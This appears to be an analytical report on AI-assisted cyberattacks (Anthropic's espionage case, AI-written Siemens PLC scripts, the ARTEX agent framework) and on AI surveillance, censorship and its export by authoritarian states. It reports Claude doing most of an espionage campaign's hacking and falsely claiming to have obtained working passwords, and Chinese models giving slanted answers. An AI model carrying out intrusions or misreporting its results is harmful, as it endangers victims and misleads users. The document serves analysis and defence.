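The company that runs a model usually has the best evidence that hackers used it, because it can see what they asked for and what the model did. Victims have only the traces on their own networks. In October 2025 the security company Volexity was highly confident that a group it tracked used language models, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Volexity cautioned that no single clue could prove this and relied on several together, including the pace of the work and some "nonsensical decisions".

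The share of work that AI did can be misleading, because a person who does 5% of the work may still make the most important decisions, such as choosing the victim and approving the break-in.

Whether an attack needed AI is the hardest thing to establish. In a hypothetical case, a gang working by hand attacks ten organisations a month and breaks into one. With AI, it attacks 50 and breaks into five. A skilled hacker could have broken into any of the five by hand, yet four of the break-ins would not have happened without AI. An investigator who examines only one victim can't tell whether it is one of those four.

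### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented early case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected hackers using its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state, banned its accounts over the next ten days and notified the authorities.

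According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords, moved through networks and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from studying a network to breaking in. They also had the final say on which data to take.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The person's share of the time was about 1 to 14%. Anthropic said it based its overall figure on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but it did not publish the calculation.

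Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts had two main complaints. The first was that they could check very little of Anthropic's account. Companies that report a hacking campaign usually publish technical traces that others can look for in their own networks, but Anthropic published none. It also gave no evidence for blaming China. The Stack quoted a security specialist who dismissed the report for this reason. It also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta published open models, so both companies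 had commercial interests in the argument.

The other complaint was about how autonomous the attacks were. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa described "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. She doubted the 90% figure and thought existing software and scripts could be about as efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but worried that AI had largely coordinated them.

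Anthropic has strong evidence that the hackers used AI, because it had the records of their requests, but its public evidence about who they were is much weaker. Mitrokotsa is probably right that ordinary scripts could have done much of the searching, but it would have been hard to write scripts that picked out the stolen documents a spy would want. A well-funded state group could probably have attacked the same organisations without AI, though perhaps not so many at once.

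The hackers targeted chemical manufacturers, which count as critical infrastructure in the United States, but Anthropic did not say that they had breached any. It described the theft of information and did not report any attempt to disrupt a plant.

Anthropic has since reported other cases. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they got AI to coordinate a series of tasks, rather than for their technical skill. The study covers only people Anthropic caught misusing its own models, so it can't show how common such attacks are.

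### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

The NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026) that hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens S7 machine controllers in the United States. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

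The agencies called this "an active threat", but they reported only study and preparation. An intruder can study a controller, or even test ways to interfere with it, without stopping a pump, spoiling a product or switching off a safety device. The agencies thought the hackers were "likely" developing their abilities and preparing to disrupt operations. They listed possible consequences, including injuries and broken equipment, but did not report that any had happened. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also described the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

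The advisory does not make clear whether the hackers had changed data on controllers or only read it. In one passage the agencies wrote that the hackers were doing both, and in another they treated changes as a future step. Changing a controller's data may alter what a pump does, whereas reading a tank's water level has no effect on the equipment. The hackers may have made small test changes without trying to disrupt anything, but the agencies did not say so.

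The agencies also did not say how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They might have recovered the scripts, received information from an AI company or intercepted the hackers' messages. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that several agencies referred questions to the NSA and the White House, which did not reply before publication.

AI reportedly had a narrower role than in the espionage campaign. It helped people write and improve code, and the agencies did not describe an agent that ran the attacks by itself. They said AI had "dramatically" reduced the skill and time needed to produce working tools for industrial systems. If so, people who could not previously have attacked a controller may now be able to try. But the hackers used known flaws and weak passwords on equipment reachable from the internet, so a skilled group could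 have attacked the same controllers without AI.

Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that this was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take little effort. That may be too pessimistic, because the attacks on Ukraine's grid showed that an intruder with access still has to understand the plant and get past its staff. Proctor also sells protection against such attacks, but the agencies agreed with him that many owners don't know their controllers are exposed.

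The agencies did not identify the hackers in their August advisory. Iran was an obvious suspect, because a month earlier American agencies had said that Iran-linked hackers were attacking controllers from Siemens and other manufacturers. Dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had also reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranians. But different groups can attack the same equipment, so the similar targets do not prove that Iran was responsible.

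Iran-linked hackers had already caused more harm in a campaign against Rockwell controllers. VPNCentral's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* reports that American agencies dated these attacks to at least March 2026 and said the attacks had disrupted operations and caused financial losses. In some cases the hackers falsified the data on operators' screens, which could lead staff to make a dangerous mistake. AI had no reported role in these attacks. Greig mentioned it only in connection with the Siemens scripts, and that campaign caused no reported damage.

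### ARTEX and the warnings of late 2026

ARTEX, the tool in the FBI's December alert, is free software that lets a language model operate tools for testing a network's defences. A person gives it a goal in ordinary words, and its AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Its developer, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua, removed the original from the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026 and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

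By then, other people had copies of ARTEX. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the developer removed the original. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count measures how far the tool has spread, not how many attackers have it.

The FBI had first warned about ARTEX on 13 November, in an alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI said hackers had used the tool since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including energy, health care and telecommunications. In some cases they took under three hours to get from choosing a target to gaining powerful access. The examples mainly involved data. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and a break-in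 that affected customers of a cloud backup service led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 other organisations.

On 5 December the FBI extended the warning to other AI tools. It called the attacks "largely automated" and said the campaigns against infrastructure, government and law enforcement had been under way since at least October. It did not explain why this date was later than the August date for ARTEX, but it may have been describing a newer group of attacks.

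The FBI also listed government and law enforcement among the "critical infrastructure sectors". The official American definition includes government, so stealing a police database counts as an attack on infrastructure, just as stopping a water pump would. The FBI named no victims, so outsiders can't tell whether the hackers reached any industrial equipment.

According to ThreatRoundup, which summarised a report by The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The attacks could still have been "largely automated", because a person can choose a target in a minute and leave the software running for hours. The FBI is a better source than either site, and it emphasised automation more than supervision.

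Human supervision may also be declining. In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). People still decided to launch the attack. Google said the tools left a lot of evidence behind because they worked quickly rather than stealthily.

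CISA based its warning on its own work with victims. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published on 1 December, the agency said that by November it had dealt with "numerous incidents" in which hackers used ARTEX or similar tools against federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations. The word "numerous" leaves the scale unclear. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

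Switzerland's cyber security centre confirmed in late November that an AI agent had helped to break into organisations, including infrastructure operators in at least two sectors, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). These were the first such attacks the centre had confirmed. Italy's cyber agency described a similar system in which one AI agent gave tasks to five others, and said the system had compromised large numbers of computers within hours.

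### How much did AI add?

CISA said that these AI tools let hackers work faster, attack more organisations and try more ways in, but did not change their techniques or the flaws they exploited. On that view, hackers could have carried out most of the attacks before, but would not have had time for so many.

Greig reported Amazon's finding that Chinese hackers had used Cairn, a tool similar to ARTEX, while breaking into universities in Asia, and had allegedly used it to find a previously unknown flaw. If Amazon is right, AI can sometimes give attackers a new way in. Microsoft also said that prominent Chinese state-backed groups had begun to use ARTEX. This doesn't change the evidence on older intrusions such as Volt Typhoon, which happened before ARTEX existed.

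The agencies and private researchers differ on how much AI helps beginners. The FBI said ARTEX allowed people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals were still learning to use the free tools and that some were asking for tutors on Russian-language forums. He expects the bigger change to come when someone sells the attacks as a ready-made service.

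The best public evidence of the overall effect is rough. Companies that help hacking victims told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. If AI caused the whole increase, 23 to 50% of the current breaches would not have happened without it. But other causes could account for part of the rise, and these companies may simply have gained customers.

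### Has AI caused a physical outage?

None of the attacks in the table led to a publicly confirmed physical outage.

| Case | Evidence of AI's involvement | AI's part | Likely without AI? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Anthropic's own records | Most of the tactical work | Yes, but probably with fewer targets | Stolen data |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Agencies' statement, with no source given | Writing scripts | Yes, by skilled hackers | Reconnaissance and preparation |
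| ARTEX and similar tools, 2026 | Victims' reports, investigations and traces of the tools | Many stages of an intrusion | Some attacks, but more slowly | Break-ins and stolen data |
| Swiss operators, 2026 | Government confirmation | Help with the intrusion | Unclear | Break-ins |

Coincidences in timing led some people to suspect otherwise. The FBI issued its first ARTEX alert during a series of American outages that affected Microsoft 365 and several large banks and halted air traffic nationwide for hours. According to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), officials linked none of the outages to ARTEX, AI or a cyberattack. Skinner later reported that officials blamed most of them on technical faults, though the Agriculture Department reported a cyber incident.

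Stanton noted that the causes of some outages were still unclear. An AI-assisted attack could also go unrecognised, because only investigators might find signs of an AI tool, and an operator could keep their findings secret. So the lack of a public case doesn't prove that no such attack has happened. But a government that wanted to persuade people of the danger would have good reason to publicise a clear example, and none of the warnings discussed here includes one.

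After discovering AI-assisted attacks on its networks, the Canadian government said it might take some public web pages and services offline while it installed fixes. For people who need those services, the effect would be much like that of an attack.

### What the agencies told operators to do

CISA's advice is mostly familiar. It recommends that organisations remove equipment from the internet where they can, install security updates quickly and require more than a password to log in. It also advises them to give each account only the access it needs, divide their networks so that an intruder can't easily move between parts, and keep activity records on a separate, protected system. Fixing old weaknesses is still a good defence if hackers are using them faster.

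Having several barriers is especially useful against an attacker who can try many routes. Suppose each route into a network has three barriers, and an intruder has a 50% chance of getting past each barrier. The intruder then has a 12.5% chance of getting in by any one route. An AI agent that tries ten independent routes has about a 74% chance of getting in at least once. If the organisation halves the intruder's chance at every barrier, the agent's chance falls to about 15%.

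The FBI said AI-assisted attacks often combined several minor weaknesses to gain control of a network. It therefore advised organisations to prioritise weaknesses that could lead to their most important systems, even if a standard list ranked other flaws as more severe. It also recommended automated security tests, because occasional manual tests measure only how well a network withstands attackers working at human speed. Constantin (2026) reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the bureau wanted the first steps of containment to run automatically too.

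Automatic containment needs more care at a power station or waterworks, because cutting off a controller at the wrong moment could stop the process it runs. CISA recommends deciding in advance who may take which containment steps and testing those steps first, which is safer there.

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA told owners of Siemens controllers to begin by listing every one they had. Owners should then make sure nobody can reach the controllers from the internet, set passwords, and test updates away from live equipment before installing them. Staff should look for unexplained changes to a controller's program and for connections at unusual hours. The agencies also told owners to share the advisory with outside contractors, who may have set up remote access that the owners don't know about.

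## How AI strengthens surveillance and censorship in authoritarian states

A government can watch and silence its own people by putting up cameras, ordering companies to hand over records and making censorship a condition of doing business. AI reduces the staff needed, because software can match faces and read messages, work that would otherwise occupy thousands of officials. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese police buy facial recognition after unrest, and some evidence that it helps them suppress later unrest. It is less clear that AI makes authoritarian governments stronger overall, since rulers who frighten people into silence also lose a source of information.

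### What counts as digital repression

The agencies define digital repression as the use of digital technology to control public debate and keep leaders in power. This definition comes from the National Intelligence Council's *Digital Repression Growing Globally, Threatening Freedoms*, dated October 2022 and declassified in April 2023. Because the definition depends on purpose, a traffic camera becomes a tool of repression when police use it to find out who went to a protest.

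The council listed four main tools:

- Censorship blocks or removes information. In 2021 there were 182 internet shutdowns in 34 countries.
- Disinformation misleads the public. Early that year, Russian authorities tried to hinder protests by labelling messages from Aleksey Navalny's foundation as spam.
- Mass surveillance watches whole populations.
- Spyware gives a government access to one person's phone, often without the owner tapping anything.

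The council counted the treatment of critics and emigrants abroad as repression, but not cyberattacks or attempts to sway foreign elections or public opinion. Fake accounts that threaten a Uyghur activist in Paris are therefore repression, but if the same accounts argue with American voters, that is an influence operation.

### How the warning developed from 2020 to 2023

American analysts had not always separated the two. In April 2020 the council wrote a memorandum, which became public in 2022 as ODNI's *Cyber Operations Enabling Expansive Digital Authoritarianism*. Federal News Network's *How cyber threats, and threat intelligence, are changing* quotes the memorandum's central judgment that authoritarian governments were using espionage, cyberattacks and influence operations to extend political control "beyond their borders".

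In the memorandum, the analysts presented surveillance inside China mainly as the model for this wider effort. According to The Washington Times (2022), they said police in the city of Zhengzhou were automatically linking faces with the identification numbers of mobile phones, both captured by equipment in housing complexes. The police were connecting these records to a citywide network that also held licence plates, phone numbers and social media information.

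By October 2022 the council had put domestic repression first. It judged that digital methods of limiting dissent would "probably" become more pervasive, targeted and complex over the next few years. Officials blacked out large parts of the assessment before releasing it, including everything under "Mass Surveillance", the listed tool that depends most on AI.

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, declassified the assessment on 24 April 2023 and spoke about it the same day at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. In *Digital Authoritarianism*, Haines (2023) said repression threatened national security because the spread of its tools made it harder to support democracy abroad and easier for authoritarians to prevail. She expected generative AI to make those tools more sophisticated and harder to counter.

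Haines's host asked why an intelligence chief was giving this speech instead of the Secretary of State. Haines replied that her agencies could explain how repression was happening. She also wanted to distinguish intelligence services that are bound by laws and oversight from those that rulers use against their own people. She accepted that Americans should discuss fears of such methods "creeping into our own system".

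Her argument relied on President Biden's view that the struggle for democratic government was the defining challenge of the time. ODNI was probably following other priorities when it left repression out of its 2026 assessment.

### What AI makes cheaper

Secret police needed a lot of staff to open letters and follow people. East Germany's Stasi employed about 91,000 people in 1989, in a country of some 16 million. AI saves some of that labour, though how much depends on the tool.

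| Tool | Work that people did | What AI can take over | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Reading posts | Finding and deleting most banned material | Satire, coded speech, less common languages |
| Disinformation | Writing and acting | Producing text, voices and fake personas | People may not believe it |
| Mass surveillance | Watching screens and comparing records | Matching faces, phones and vehicles | Errors and databases that don't fit together |
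| Spyware | Reading the contents of a phone | Transcribing, translating and searching them | Somebody still has to get into the phone |

Censorship shows most clearly how much labor AI can save. Suppose a platform carries 100 million posts a day and a censor needs ten seconds to read each one. Reading them all would take about 35,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If software could settle 99% of the posts, about 350 people could check the rest. These numbers are invented, but with savings on this scale, a government might monitor ordinary conversation that it would once have ignored.

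AI already does much of China's online censorship, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that advises the Australian government. The researchers reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still hired people to judge satire, coded speech and changes in what was politically sensitive. Human censors also handled posts in Uyghur and Tibetan. The Chinese state is paying for language models that can monitor minority languages, because companies have little commercial reason to build them.

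Chinese law makes companies responsible for censoring their own services, which has created a market for censorship software. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell it to smaller firms that could not have built their own.

Users can sometimes fool AI censorship filters. The National Intelligence Council noted that in April 2022, WeChat users got a video critical of Shanghai's COVID-19 lockdown past an AI filter for a while by posting it upside down or as a mirror image. But a company can train its filter on each trick, and users then have to find another.

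The council also expected governments to replace many internet shutdowns with more precise blocking, which disrupts fewer people and so causes fewer complaints. That had not happened by the time of Haines's speech, in which she reported at least 187 shutdowns in 2022, a record, including 18 in Iran. Cutting off a whole region is imprecise and expensive, but it works quickly and doesn't require AI.

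In surveillance, AI saves police the work of linking a picture of a stranger on a street to a name, an address and a list of contacts, without which the picture is of little use. NED (2025), an American foundation that supports democracy abroad, describes "city brains", Chinese systems that combine data from many sources. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021, according to press reports cited by Ryan and colleagues. The system also handles rubbish collection and illegal parking, but a 2023 contract for one town in the district called for software that would raise an alarm when crowds gathered.

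In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. Surveillance systems did not stop the demonstrations from starting, but police later traced people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and visited them at home to warn them. Facial recognition alone could not easily have identified these people. Police also had phone trackers and databases, and the combination left protesters with few ways to stay anonymous.

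### Flagging people before they act

The National Intelligence Council warned that regimes might use AI to predict who would become a dissident and target them before they acted, "regardless of the accuracy of their predictions". Most of these predictions would be wrong because dissidents are rare, just as most alarms about a rare missile attack are false.

In a hypothetical city of 10 million people, 1,000 are organising protests. Software that correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of other residents would flag 990 of the organisers. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,000 residents, or about 100,000 people. Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be organisers.

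A democratic court should find that list almost useless, but a government that fears protest may be satisfied with it, because the police have caught nearly all the organisers and the errors mostly harm people who can't complain. If nobody knows what the software looks for, residents may also avoid harmless behaviour in case it puts them on the list. The errors do harm the government somewhat, since officers waste time on 100,000 people and may turn some of them into opponents.

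Ryan and colleagues report that in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, early versions of the police software, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, wrongly classified some people as high risk. Police had orders to follow the software without question. This went beyond automation bias, because officers had to obey the software even if they didn't trust it.

In Shanghai, an AI system reviews evidence and recommends sentences, and a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the system has to explain why and seek approval. Two academics who gained access to a related system found that prosecutors told defendants what it recommended, but not what data and methods it used or how accurate it was. Chinese courts convicted 99.7% of defendants in 2024 and acquitted only 418 people, so AI can hardly make a guilty verdict more likely, but it can speed up cases and make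 it harder for prosecutors to be lenient.

Ryan and colleagues took much of this from procurement documents, state media and police announcements. They acknowledge that officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the abilities described may be marketing. For example, a town's contract for crowd alarms doesn't show that the alarms work.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

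*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether the technology works. The economists matched news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition companies. They compared data by prefecture, usually a city and the countryside around it, for each quarter of a year.

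When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varied, the authorities' security purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This means that about 18 more incidents were followed by less than one extra contract. Purchases of surveillance cameras rose more, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Police forces that had bought AI later hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

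Something else, such as a growing local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Bad weather may keep people off the streets but has little to do with police budgets. The effect on purchases was larger in this analysis, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

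It was harder to find out whether the technology reduced later unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. The economists instead measured how much unrest followed when the weather favoured it, and whether this varied with how much facial recognition the local police already had. Having one standard deviation more of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, for example from four extra incidents to three. Where police had also bought many cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

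This result is less certain than the one on purchases. It narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the basic analysis, but met it when the economists controlled for population size or included all their control variables together. They also tested another possible explanation, that well-run local governments both buy more technology and have less unrest. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no significant effect, which makes that explanation less likely.

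Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as calls for a leader to go or threats of a boycott. Censorship could also distort a count based on news reports. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that they found similar results for all three kinds of incident.

They also found that AI companies benefited. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, many of them for commercial customers. Repression may therefore help fund better AI, which the police can then buy.

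These findings don't show that facial recognition keeps the Communist Party in power, and Beraja and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it does. Their contract data also end in 2019, before police could use large language models.

### What Chinese language models leave out

A Chinese national standard from 2025 sets numerical targets for censorship. Ryan and colleagues report that a model must refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden subjects, such as those that "incite subversion". It must also refuse fewer than 5% of questions on permitted subjects, so a company can't comply by building a model that refuses everything. A related set of test questions labels "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" unsafe.

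The ASPI team tested how four Chinese and two American models described about 200 images, using prompts in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Most of the images concerned sensitive subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and protests over Tibet, and the rest served as a comparison.

Alibaba's model Qwen answered fewer than 30% of prompts with sensitive images when researchers used it through Alibaba's own international service. Through an American host, it answered 98% in English, but only 80% in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and 65% in traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Alibaba's service was therefore adding its own filter, and some of the censorship was probably built into the model, where changing the host doesn't remove it. Alibaba's service also refused 15% of one set of comparison images, mainly of protests in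 other countries.

Some of the answers were harder to see through than a refusal, which at least makes it clear to the user that something is missing. When shown a photograph of a London protest by Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, Baidu's Ernie produced an English response that mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group. Its response in simplified Chinese included an instruction to resist "the infiltration of cults". In the CIVICUS interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Fergus Ryan, the study's lead author, described such practices as gaslighting, meaning that they make people doubt what is real.

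The American models also gave some guarded answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT described a portrait of the former Chinese president Hu Jintao only as a man in formal clothes, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules. The study measured what models wrote, not what users believed, and people who already distrust official news may also distrust a chatbot that repeats it.

### What AI companies have caught

OpenAI has published some direct evidence that people linked to the Chinese state want AI for surveillance. In February 2025 it described accounts whose users had worked on a tool for monitoring social media, supposedly for China's security services. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said the company had not found an AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind before. The developers seemed to have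 also used a version of Meta's free Llama model, which neither OpenAI nor Meta could have taken away from them.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes further cases. One user wanted help planning a "probe" that would search X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. The proposal did not define "high-risk".

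Other users asked ChatGPT who was funding a critical account on X and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model gave them only public information, which did not answer either question.

OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used either tool, and said the activity looked like the work of individuals rather than institutional policy. Both users wanted help with documents, and neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. The cases are better evidence of what some officials and contractors hoped to build than of what the police have. They also don't show how common such work is, because Chinese officials can more easily use Chinese models, where OpenAI can't see their requests.

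OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subject too. It presented the cases as support for "democratic AI", a phrase it had also used in a submission to the US government on AI policy. But it had the users' own requests, which are strong evidence that somebody asked for these things.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) warns of AI-based "surveillance, censorship and control", but one of its main Chinese cases is a covert campaign against building data centres in the United States, which is an influence operation under the council's definition. The same network also targeted Chinese people living abroad, which could count as repression if the aim was to silence critics.

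### Would AI mislead the rulers who use it?

China's leaders evidently think AI will help them. In November 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, held a study session on controlling the internet that endorsed the use of AI, according to European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*. But they could be wrong about what makes them secure. *Strong Yet Brittle* (Mansted, 2020) noted that some analysts think digital authoritarianism helps such regimes last longer, but its title points to the risk that it also makes them brittle.

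The main objection is that repression distorts the information rulers need. People who know the state reads their messages stop writing what they think. Local officials hide bad news to protect their careers. An AI system then learns from what is left and summarizes it neatly for the leadership. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could worsen autocrats' decisions in this way, by repeating their own assumptions back to them.

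Better software can't solve this problem by itself. Suppose 40% of a city's people oppose a new policy, but nine out of ten opponents keep quiet, while all the supporters speak up. Of every 1,000 people, 600 supporters and 40 opponents post their views. An AI system that reads every post correctly will report about 6% opposition. The ruler may go ahead with the policy and be surprised by the protests.

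Rulers made such mistakes without AI. During China's Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the state kept taking grain from starving villages. In March 2022 Jeremy Fleming, then the head of GCHQ, said that Vladimir Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him the truth about the war in Ukraine. American intelligence officials have come close to the same argument. Haines described authoritarian leaders' view of the world as "often clouded by paranoia", and the National Intelligence Council expected repression to distort public information further, but neither asked whether AI would make those leaders' decisions worse.

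There are good replies to the objection. Surveillance can tell rulers things that frightened officials would hide. A central government that reads complaints about a corrupt mayor can remove the mayor before people protest, and the council noted that the Chinese party tries to head off challenges partly by "demonstrating its responsiveness". Some kinds of data are also hard for citizens to fake, because even people who hide their opinions have to travel, shop and carry phones. Rulers could give their own analysts an uncensored model, although the analysts might still be afraid to pass on its answers.

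The objection is therefore stronger for AI that gauges public support for leaders than for facial recognition. Facial recognition can identify a person who attended a protest even if people hide their opinions, while gauging support depends on honest ones. Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition, and their evidence that it works doesn't show that AI can gauge public support. Nobody has yet published a comparable measurement of whether AI improves or damages an autocrat's decisions.

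The blank-paper protests support both sides of the argument. Despite having hundreds of millions of cameras, the government let anger over the lockdowns build until people demonstrated in the streets, and it dropped most restrictions within weeks. But it also identified many of the protesters and remained in power. It is not publicly known whether any monitoring system gave a warning, or whether officials passed one on to the leadership.

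AI could also make a ruler harder to remove and more likely to blunder. That would be the worst outcome for the people under such a government, because they would suffer from its mistakes and find it harder to protest. It could also endanger other countries if a leader safe from revolt at home started a war because of an overly optimistic forecast.

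## The spread of AI surveillance abroad and its use by democracies

Companies in China and elsewhere sell surveillance technology around the world, so tools that strengthen one authoritarian government could strengthen others. US agencies have supported this worry with counts of the governments that bought such tools, but the counts don't cover how those governments used them. The best available study suggests that governments often buy the technology when they face unrest, but it offers much weaker evidence that buying it makes them more authoritarian. Many buyers are democracies. In 2026 the American government blacklisted the AI company Anthropic after the company insisted on two limits, one of them on mass surveillance of Americans.

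### What the agencies counted

In its 2022 assessment, the National Intelligence Council wrote that by 2019 Huawei and other Chinese companies had provided mass surveillance technology in roughly 60 countries or were negotiating to do so. They sold cameras, sensors and software under programmes called "Safe City" and "Smart City", which can be used to manage traffic as well as follow people. The council did not say how many of the 60 countries had signed a contract, so the figure could include negotiations that later failed.

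The figure of at least 74 countries in ODNI's 2024 threat assessment counts governments that signed a contract for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, whether or not they still use it. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot had published the same number in a 2023 study for the Carnegie Endowment, which also included tools for extracting data from seized phones. They classed 30 of the 74 governments as democracies, so the figure isn't a count of authoritarian states. It also reveals little about China, because they found that 56 of the governments had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it.

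The council's own figure for spyware was much lower. It wrote in October 2022 that "at least 24 countries" were using commercial surveillance tools of this kind, but officials blacked out the words that followed, and those words may have narrowed the count. Also, the number of governments using a product at one time will normally be lower than the number that bought it over 13 years.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer count of surveillance exports. The economists searched company announcements and news reports for sales of facial-recognition AI and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. Among the world's 100 largest economies, China had sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

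| Figure | What it counts | Period | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly 60 countries | Chinese surveillance systems, supplied or under negotiation | By 2019 | Includes unfinished deals |
| 83 countries | Announced Chinese sales of surveillance AI | 2008–2021 | Includes private buyers; misses unannounced deals |
| At least 24 countries | Use of commercial spyware | October 2022 | Partly blacked out |
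| At least 74 countries | Contracts for commercial spyware | 2011–2023 | Includes contracts that have ended |

The economists counted a wider range of sales and left out negotiations, so the difference between 60 and 83 customers doesn't necessarily mean that China gained any. They also found that American companies are large exporters, with 211 deals to China's 238.

### Why governments buy surveillance technology

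Chinese companies and officials might push AI surveillance on other governments with aid, subsidies or technical help. Governments might already want more control over their people and look for whatever provides it. Or officials who had no plans for repression might begin it because the technology their government bought makes it easy.

Each explanation calls for a different response. If sellers create the demand for surveillance, restricting exports should reduce it, but a government that already wants surveillance can turn to another supplier. If the technology itself changes how officials behave, even a well-meaning democracy should be careful about buying it.

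Beraja and colleagues compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technology, such as robots and drones, which helps rule out the possibility that two countries just trade a lot of everything. They found that China's lead over other exporters in the chance of selling to a given country was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for the other technologies.

China's surveillance AI exports were 22 percentage points more likely than its other advanced exports to go to autocracies and weak democracies rather than mature democracies. American exports showed no such bias.

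The economists found little evidence that Chinese aid explained the pattern. Countries that received more aid from China were not noticeably more likely to buy surveillance AI, although the estimate was imprecise enough to allow a moderate effect. Sales bans that American companies imposed on themselves did not explain the pattern well either. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced one, and Chinese sales were already skewed towards less democratic countries before the first ban, in 2018. The economists could not test whether the Chinese government had secretly subsidised the exports.

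The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei had gone beyond supplying equipment, and that its technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied this. Even if the report is right, the officials already wanted to spy on their opponents before the technicians helped them.

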